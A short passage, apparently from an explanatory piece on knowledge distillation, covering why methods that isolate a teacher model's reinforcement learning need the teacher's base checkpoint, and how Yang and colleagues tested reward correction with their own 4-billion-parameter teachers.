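| Weight patch using the teacher's change | The checkpoint that student and teacher share | Yes |

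A method needs the teacher's base model only if it treats the teacher's reinforcement learning separately from everything else about the teacher. Without that model, a developer can still keep the student close to its own base, but this weakens everything the student learns from the teacher, including any useful knowledge from the teacher's pretraining. Yang and colleagues could not get the pre-reinforcement-learning version of their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, so they tested reward correction with 4-billion-parameter teachers they had trained.
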